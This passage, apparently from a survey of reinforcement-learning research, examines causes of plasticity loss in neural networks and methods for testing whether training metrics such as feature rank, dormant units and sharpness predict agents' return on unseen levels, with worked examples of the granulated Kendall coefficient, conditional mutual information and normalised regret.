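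Weight norm may also track plasticity loss in some networks but not in others. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, networks trained for 15 million steps on CIFAR-10 images whose labels kept changing at random. Every type of network lost plasticity as its weights grew. In networks with normalisation layers, performance on new tasks declined smoothly with this growth. In the others, the weights grew quickly and then stopped, because the units had saturated and no longer passed on gradients. The most damaged networks may therefore not have the largest weights.

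This weakens the argument in the earlier study of 128 agents that a metric can't be a cause if its correlation changes sign. *Disentangling the Causes*, which shares four authors with that study, concludes that large weights can cause plasticity loss without having a consistent relationship with plasticity. A change of sign is still good evidence against using a metric on its own to rank agents.

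### Forcing the metric to a good value

In ordinary runs, a network may have a high rank because it has learned to tell many situations apart. An extra loss can produce a high rank without that learning, for instance by making the network encode irrelevant scenery. In Gulcehre and colleagues' Atari experiments, a strong CURL loss kept the rank from collapsing but lowered the returns.

Sometimes the metrics and reward do improve together. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) adds a loss called SIGReg, which pushes the features towards an equal spread in every direction. On ten Atari games, agents trained with this loss had higher rank, fewer dormant units and higher reward. Over the full set of Atari games, the loss improved PPO in 68% of games and PQN in 89%.

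The two results suggest that the effect of raising rank depends on the method used to raise it. The higher rank under SIGReg was expected, because an even spread uses more directions. But the paper doesn't explain the large drop in dormant units, so the loss changes the network in at least one way that its designers didn't plan. Any of these changes, or another that nobody logged, could have caused the higher reward.

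### Experiments on the causes of plasticity loss

Researchers learn more by changing a suspected cause than by changing the metric. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* traced one failure to the Adam optimiser, which divides a running average of the gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. The average of the squares adapts more slowly. When the researchers suddenly reshuffled the labels that a network had memorised, its gradients jumped and the numerator grew faster than the denominator. The resulting updates were so large that most of the network's ReLU units died. Making the average of the squares adapt faster and increasing a small constant in the denominator prevented this. Dead units would have been an accurate warning in this case, but the optimiser's settings caused them.

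Networks also lost plasticity when none of their units were saturated. To find out why, the same researchers compared a network trained by gradient descent with a copy that took equally long steps in random directions. The highest curvature values rose in both, but much faster under gradient descent, and only the trained network developed conflicting gradients for different inputs. Step length can't explain these differences, because it was the same in both.

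*Disentangling the Causes* isolated two further causes:

- **Large targets.** Networks learned random numbers for a fixed set of images, with a constant added to every number. The larger the constant, the worse the networks later learned new targets, even though nothing had changed during the first stage. This matters for value-based agents because their targets grow as they improve. An agent that earns 1 at every step, with γ at 0.99, has a value of 100.
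- **Sudden changes.** Networks learned random labels for CIFAR-10 images, and the researchers replaced between 1% and 100% of the labels at a time, keeping the total number of replacements equal. Replacing 1% at a time did little harm, and larger fractions did progressively more.

These causes are independent, so removing one does not stop the others from doing harm. In the label-changing experiments, combining layer normalisation with a penalty on large weights gave the best protection. On Atari, the penalty interfered with learning, so the researchers used layer normalisation alone and got modest, consistent gains. Klein and colleagues note that layer normalisation greatly helps SAC agents in the simulated dog tasks but harms them on MetaWorld.

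Several independent causes of plasticity loss would also explain why the metrics are inconsistent. A metric that responds to one cause will predict plasticity loss in runs where that cause varies, but miss it in runs where another does. For example, a count of dead units would detect the Adam failure, but a network can lose plasticity because of large targets while its units still respond.

Klein and colleagues describe a cleaner intervention called *plasticity injection*, which tests whether lost plasticity is holding an agent back. It freezes the network's final layers and adds the difference between two identical fresh copies, only one of which can learn:

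value = frozen old layers + trainable new layers − frozen copy of the new layers

The new parts cancel each other out at first, so the switch itself doesn't change the agent's values or choices. If the return then improves substantially, the problem was probably that the old layers couldn't learn.

More recent work has not settled what causes plasticity loss. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) argues that most fixes alter the network without explaining why the loss occurs or how its mechanisms contribute to it. Klein and colleagues write that the field has "identified correlations but rarely established causation". Even if the causes were clear, most of these experiments would not show how an agent does on unseen levels, because they measure the ability to fit new data or the return on the training task.

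### The case for keeping the metrics

Even if most of the objections are right, people who use these metrics can still defend the narrower claim that a severe collapse of the features is a reliable warning. *V-Simba* says that maximising feature diversity may not be crucial but that preventing feature collapse is critical. The earlier results on severely low rank support this.

This claim carries over to new levels better than the others do, because a network that gives nearly the same output for every screen will play badly on any level. Collapse therefore predicts a low test return, but its absence predicts very little. Checking for collapse is most useful in offline training, where researchers have no return to watch.

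A second defence is that a diagnostic can be useful in one setup even if it fails in others. Gulcehre and colleagues used effective rank to choose a learning rate for their ReLU agents, and in six of nine Atari games this worked about as well as choosing it by having the agents play. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides a similar case with networks of a single design, SimBa. Large networks with all their connections had many dormant units and collapsing gradients late in training, and resets improved their returns significantly. Large networks with many connections missing had neither problem, and resets did not help them. The metrics therefore indicated which networks would benefit from resets, although this is a comparison of two kinds of network on their training tasks.

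Klein and colleagues recommend that studies of plasticity always report the norm of the weights, the norm and spectrum of the gradients, and the largest curvature value. They leave out feature rank and dormant units, which they regard as downstream effects that weight and gradient norms capture better. But the correlations of weight norm and gradient norm with generalisation also changed sign between studies, so a standard list would make studies easier to compare but would not make any single metric a dependable predictor.

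Under the fixed-setup defence, researchers have to establish the link again in each new setup. To link a training metric to test return, as with the weight predictors of Moulin and Elbers, they have to run many agents on unseen levels, which is the measurement the metric is supposed to replace.

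## How to test a metric fairly

A fair test of whether a metric predicts test return has to separate the metric from the settings that affect it. Researchers developed most of the testing methods on image classifiers, which take much less compute to train than agents. These methods also work for agents with a few changes, though the findings about classifiers may not apply.

### Comparing runs that differ in one setting

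In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 image classifiers and checked how well about 40 measures predicted the generalisation gap, here training accuracy minus test accuracy. For the main experiment, they chose three values each for batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for every combination, 2,187 in all. The other classifiers came from repeats and a second dataset, SVHN.

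The researchers stopped training each network when its training loss had fallen to the same low value. If they had trained every network for the same number of steps, some would have fitted the training images more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted the generalisation gap.

Because the grid contains every combination, each network has counterparts that differ from it in only one setting. The *granulated Kendall coefficient* uses only these comparisons:

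ψ for a setting = average of τ over all groups of runs that differ only in that setting

granulated coefficient = average of ψ over all settings

Here is an invented example with six agents. Each cell gives an agent's metric, then its test return.

| Batch size | Low learning rate | Medium learning rate | High learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 |
| Large | 2, 1 | 4, 3 | 6, 5 |

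The six agents form 15 pairs, of which 12 are concordant and 3 discordant, so the pooled τ is 9/15, or 0.6. When only the learning rate varies, the metric and the test return rise together, so ψ is +1. When only the batch size varies, the agent with the higher metric always has the lower test return, so ψ is −1. The granulated coefficient is the average of the two, 0. The separate values of ψ are more useful than either summary, because relying on the pooled τ would mean picking the wrong batch size every time, and relying on the average would mean discarding a metric that ranks learning rates perfectly.

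Jiang and colleagues illustrate the danger of pooling with an imaginary measure that ranks networks by depth and orders those of equal depth at random. On their networks, it would have a pooled τ of 0.362 but a granulated coefficient of only 0.11.

The next table gives their results for two real measures. A plus sign means higher values went with a larger gap. Sharpness is the inverse of the largest proportional change to the weights, in the worst direction, that keeps training error at or below 10%. The last column uses only a rule of thumb about the setting, such as "more dropout means a smaller gap", without measuring the network.

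| Setting varied | Sharpness | Weight norm | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.570 | 0.236 | 0.652 |
| Dropout | 0.148 | −0.516 | 0.969 |
| Learning rate | 0.762 | 0.174 | 0.733 |
| Depth | 0.824 | 0.330 | 0.909 |
| Optimiser | 0.297 | 0.187 | −0.055 |
| Weight decay | 0.741 | 0.124 | 0.735 |
| Width | 0.269 | −0.170 | 0.171 |
| Granulated coefficient | 0.516 | 0.052 | – |
| Pooled τ | 0.484 | 0.073 | – |

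Sharpness was among the best measures, but the rule of thumb beat it for batch size, dropout and depth. On average, weight norm appears unrelated to the gap because a negative link under dropout cancels several positive ones. In theory, a third measure, based on how far each layer can stretch its input, should rise with the gap, but its coefficient was negative for all seven settings.

Even a near-perfect predictor can have a granulated coefficient of only about 0.5. Jiang and colleagues ranked networks by their true generalisation gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points. This ranking scored 0.487, because many of the networks had almost the same gap.

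### Conditional mutual information

A second test measures how much a metric reveals to someone who already knows some of the settings. It became the only ranking criterion in a competition on predicting generalisation, whose rules Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, set out. For every pair of runs, one notes which has the higher metric and which has the larger gap. The runs are then sorted into groups that share the same values for a chosen set of settings, S, and

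score given S = I(order of metrics; order of gaps | S) / H(order of gaps | S)

H, the conditional entropy, is the uncertainty about which run in a pair has the larger gap. I, the conditional mutual information, is the part of that uncertainty that the metric removes. The score is 0 if the metric gives no information about which gap is larger and 1 if it fully determines the answer. The score is calculated with zero, one and two settings in S, and the lowest result is the metric's final score.

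A measure that depends only on depth scores 0, because it has the same value for all networks of equal depth. In the study of 10,000 classifiers, the number of parameters, which depends only on depth and width, scored 0.00.

If test return replaces the gap in the six-agent example, 80% of the pairs agree. With no settings known, the score is 1 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8, or 0.28. It rises to 1 when either the batch size or the learning rate is known, although with the learning rate known the metric points to the worse agent every time. Mutual information ignores direction, so a metric that is always wrong counts as fully informative, and anyone who uses this test also has to report the sign of the relationship.

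The test can't rule out every confounder either. Fixing all seven settings would leave only one network in each group, with nothing to compare it to. The test fixes at most two, so at least five others can still affect both the metric and the generalisation gap.

### Hidden tasks

Competitors submitted code that took a trained network and its training data and returned a number. There were eight tasks, each a set of networks trained on one image dataset with different settings, for a total of 550 networks. Competitors could download two tasks and see their scores on two more. Scores on the last four, which stayed hidden, decided the winner.

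In *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, the winners, Natekar and Sharma (2020), report results for three measures on all eight tasks. Two estimate how far training images lie from the border between classes, after blending pairs of images or altering single ones. The third is a score for how tightly the network's features cluster by class, multiplied by the network's error on blends of two images from the same class. The table averages their scores, which are out of 100.

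| Measure | Four open tasks | Four hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on blended images | 31.6 | 13.9 |
| Margin on altered images | 30.1 | 9.3 |
| Clustering × blending error | 19.9 | 22.9 |

The measure that won the competition came last of the three on the open tasks. Its scores ranged from 0.00 on one task to 43.99 on another. *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks* (2020), by another entrant, also found that the most predictive measure differed from task to task.

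In *Input margins can predict generalization too*, Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) later did better on the hidden tasks, averaging 27.0 without using them for tuning. They measured the distance from each training image to the class border, but only in the few directions in which the training images vary most. This restriction raised the average Kendall's τ with test accuracy from 0.24 to 0.66. Without it, τ was negative on two tasks. Even the restricted measure scored only 5.1 on one task, compared with 51.5 on its best.

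### The worst setting

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argue against using averages at all, because an average can hide complete failures. They argue that a measure that explains why networks generalise should work in every setting studied. To test 24 measures, they trained ten networks at each of 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, dataset and training-set size.

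Their test compares two combinations of settings that differ in only one setting and records how often the measure puts the networks in the wrong order. This *sign-error* is 0 if the measure is always right, about 0.5 if it does no better than chance, and 1 if it is always wrong. They then look at the worst comparison instead of the average. Every one of the 24 measures had a sign-error of 1 for at least one change of setting. One measure related to sharpness did well when the depth rose from 3 blocks to 4 but failed completely when it rose from 4 to 5.

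This standard is harsh, since a larger grid gives every measure more chances to fail. Dziugaite and colleagues start from these failures to find out where a measure is dependable. Most measures, for instance, correctly predicted the effect of adding training data.

They also removed comparisons in which the two gaps were too close to tell apart. With 10,000 test images, their rule drops pairs whose gaps differ by less than about two percentage points. This left 328 of the 4,000 comparisons in which only the width changed. Without this filter, a measure can fail because it did not predict noise.

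### Images that differ from the training set

The classifiers in these studies faced test images much like their training images. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, trained three types of network on CIFAR-10 and tested them on corrupted and slightly perturbed versions of its images. This is closer to testing an agent in a game with altered colours. Measures that predicted the gap on clean images did not reliably predict it on altered ones. Results also varied by type of network. For corrupted images, measures of how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy had an average coefficient of 0.355 in one type, but 0.044 and 0.092 in the other two.

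They also tested how well each measure works for choosing a network. In each of 26 sets of trained networks, a rule picked one, and they computed the *normalised regret* of that choice. The regret is 0 if the rule picked the network with the smallest gap on altered images and 1 if it picked the one with the largest.

| Rule for choosing | Average normalised regret | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 0.132 | 0.084 to 0.188 |
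| Size of the gradient with respect to the input | 0.135 | 0.088 to 0.189 |
| Accuracy on held-out clean images | 0.178 | 0.111 to 0.255 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360 to 0.426 |
| Loss on held-out clean images | 0.435 | 0.302 to 0.573 |

The two best measures clearly beat random choice, but their intervals overlap with that of plain accuracy on held-out images. Nakai and colleagues also warn that the network with the smallest gap may have low accuracy on both kinds of image, like the weak agents whose gaps are small because they were poorly trained.

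### Before training any agents

A fair test begins with a written definition of the metric that specifies the formula, threshold, layer, states in the batch, time of measurement and expected sign of the correlation. Without one, researchers can easily try variations until one correlates with test return. For example, five thresholds for dormancy, three layers and three moments in training make 45 versions of one metric. If the versions were independent and none was linked to test return, there would be a 90% chance that at least one passed a 5% significance test. Versions of one metric are related, so the true chance is lower, but still far above 5%.

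The same applies to rules about which runs to include. Nakai and colleagues kept only networks with a training loss of 0.01 or less, and acknowledge that they did not set this limit in advance. Removing it changed the comparison between two families of measures.

The choice of states also affects the comparison. If each agent's metric is computed on states that the agent visited itself, a better agent supplies a more varied batch, which alone may raise its feature rank. Using the same stored states for every agent avoids this, although weak agents may never have visited some of them. Either choice is defensible if it is the same for every run.

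### Which runs to train and what to record

The sweep should vary several settings and include every combination, because the granulated coefficient compares runs that differ in only one setting. Three values each of learning rate, batch size, network width and entropy bonus make 81 combinations, or 6,480 runs with five seeds on each of the 16 ProcGen games. Two values per setting would cut this to 1,280 runs. Nauman and colleagues trained nearly 18,000 runs on simulated control tasks, so studies of this size are possible, though they take a lot of compute. The number of training levels should either stay fixed or count as one of the settings.

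Each trained agent's training return, test return and the gap between them should be measured in fresh episodes, using the same rule for choosing actions. The score of random play on the same levels should also be recorded. Mouton and colleagues note that ranking the competition's networks by gap or by test accuracy gave nearly the same order, because every network had almost the same training loss. Reinforcement learning agents end training with very different returns, so the two rankings can differ, and test return should be the main outcome.

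Training every agent for a fixed number of steps and then accounting for training return, for example with a partial correlation, is safer than copying the classifiers' stopping rule by ending each run at the same training return. That rule would exclude every agent that never reached the chosen return. Jiang and colleagues lost fewer than 5% of their networks this way, but a sweep over agents can lose far more.

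Test return is noisy because of the choice of test levels and luck in training. In CoinRun, where an agent wins or loses each level, the noise rule of Dziugaite and colleagues would drop pairs of agents that differ by less than about nine percentage points on 500 test levels, or about two on 10,000. The noise from the choice of levels is easy to reduce with a level generator, which can supply more of them. Only more seeds can reduce the noise from training. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation between two settings with 80% reliability takes about 17 runs of each. Five seeds are too few for a single comparison, but they can be enough for a granulated coefficient, which averages over many comparisons.

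### Analysing each game separately

The basic result is a table of ψ values with one row per game and one column per setting, along with the average over games and the worst game. The worst game can be misleading because the estimates are noisy. Suppose a metric's true coefficient is 0.3 in all 16 games and each estimate has a standard error of 0.2. The lowest of the 16 estimates would then average about −0.05, so a metric that works in every game would seem to fail in at least one. It is more reliable to count the games in which the whole confidence interval has the wrong sign.

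The bootstrap is one way to get the intervals. It recalculates the coefficient on many random samples of the data, drawn with replacement. A claim about new games requires resampling whole games, not single runs. Nakai and colleagues resampled their 26 sets as if they were independent, but some share the same trained networks, so their intervals may be too narrow.

Ten metrics tested on 16 games make 160 tests, and at the usual 5% level about eight would be significant by chance even if no metric predicted generalisation. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the cut-off by the number of tests, which gives 0.0003 here. Juliani and Ash's joint regression has ten coefficients, so its cut-off would be 0.005. Of its four significant results, only the link between weight change and performance on unseen mazes would miss that cut-off.

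A metric also has to improve on predictors that need no extra measurement: training return, the number of training steps, and settings such as the learning rate. The rule of thumb in the study of 10,000 classifiers shows how strong these predictors can be. One direct check is to predict test return from them alone, then see whether adding the metric improves predictions on runs not used for fitting. A new metric may also duplicate older ones. *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) proposed a metric based on pruning, the smallest share of its weights that a network can keep without its training loss rising by more than 10%. The paper used conditional mutual information to check whether this metric added information beyond measures of flatness, margin and training speed.

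### New games and the cost of a wrong choice

The competition shows why the final test has to use games that were not used to choose the metric. A researcher could choose the threshold and the sign on eight ProcGen games, then test them unchanged on the other eight. A new algorithm needs a separate test, because the link between a metric and generalisation can depend on training details that seem unimportant.

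Johnson and Zhang (2023), in *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training*, measured how much an image classifier's predictions change when only the random choices in training change (*inconsistency*) and when the training set changes (*instability*). When the learning rate stayed constant during training, the sum of the two predicted the generalisation gap only among networks trained at the same rate, because higher rates left more noise in the final weights. When the researchers averaged the weights over the last part of training, the sum predicted the gap across learning rates.

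The next step is to score the metric by what a user would lose by relying on it:

normalised regret = (best test return − test return of the chosen run) / (best test return − worst test return)

Of the six agents in the earlier example, the one with the highest metric has a test return of 5, while the best has 6 and the worst has 1. The regret is (6 − 5)/(6 − 1), or 0.2, compared with an average of 0.5 for a random choice. If the learning rate is fixed and the user is choosing only the batch size, choosing by the metric gives the worse of two agents, and the regret is 1. The set of candidates should match the choice a user faces. Gulcehre and colleagues tested effective rank this way when they used it to choose learning rates. The metric should give a lower regret than choosing the run with the highest training return.

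### Changing the metric on purpose

A metric can pass all these tests without affecting generalisation. Kuhn and colleagues therefore also require that optimising a metric during training improves generalisation. Jiang and colleagues give two reasons why such an experiment can mislead. A penalty on the metric can make training harder, which hides any benefit. Ordinary training may also already move the metric in the right direction, so optimising it further does nothing even if the metric affects generalisation.

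Johnson and Zhang ran this kind of experiment. Training methods that reduced inconsistency improved performance, and in several cases the generalisation gap shrank while sharpness stayed relatively high. They conclude that inconsistency is more closely connected to the gap than sharpness is.

For agents, the intervention should change the metric and as little else as possible. The firing-rate controller in *Load Balancing Neurons* would be a good candidate. Researchers could train agents with and without it on ProcGen and measure return on unseen levels. If a second method of changing the same metric also improves test return, side effects are a less likely explanation. Researchers also need to compare training return. If it rises as much as test return, the agents have become better learners, but the gap between their returns on training levels and unseen levels hasn't narrowed.

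### When a metric is worth having

All this work is worthwhile only if the metric can do something that playing unseen levels cannot. In a game with a level generator, it usually can't. Even if every episode lasted 1,000 steps, a test of 384 episodes like Keshari's would add less than 5% to 8 million training steps, and it would directly measure what the metric is supposed to predict. Results from image classification support this. *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021) measured the accuracy of the competition's networks on artificial test images from a generative model, without training a new predictor or tuning anything. On tasks that involved CIFAR-10 or one common type of network, this method beat the top three teams by a large margin.

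However, test return doesn't explain why an agent fails. If an agent plays badly everywhere, a count of dead units may show what to repair. A metric used this way doesn't need to rank healthy agents.

In medicine or driving, an agent trained offline on recorded data may not be allowed to act until someone has chosen it. Researchers then have neither a training return nor a test return, so the only alternatives to a metric are other kinds of indirect evidence, such as the error on held-out steps. They would have to establish the metric's link to test return in a simulator and then rely on it for the real task, and a similar change of task changed the ranking of the measures in the competition. The safest use of a metric here is to reject agents whose networks have collapsed and use whatever real testing is allowed on the rest.

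**Robots.** Testing policies on a physical robot is slow and can damage the machine. Giving 50 policies 30 two-minute trials each takes 50 hours. If a metric narrows the list to ten policies, testing takes ten hours. The metric only has to keep a good policy on the list, even if it misses the best one. In the tests by Nakai and colleagues, the sharpness rule picked a network from the best fifth in 58% of sets, compared with 20% for random choice. Choosing by accuracy on held-out clean images did equally well. The equivalent for a robot is its return in simulation, so a metric should at least improve on that.

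**Early stopping.** A metric could help a team decide which training runs to stop early. If the team plans 80 runs and stops half of them after a tenth of the training, the total training falls from 80 full runs to the equivalent of 44. The test would weigh the steps saved against the test return lost when the rule stops a good run. In most games the team could also measure return on unseen levels at that point, and the metric would have to be a better guide than this early test return. It is most likely to be better in games with rare rewards, where nearly all the runs may still have a return of zero after a tenth of the training. Early return then cannot separate the runs, so even a metric with a modest link to later test return would be an improvement.
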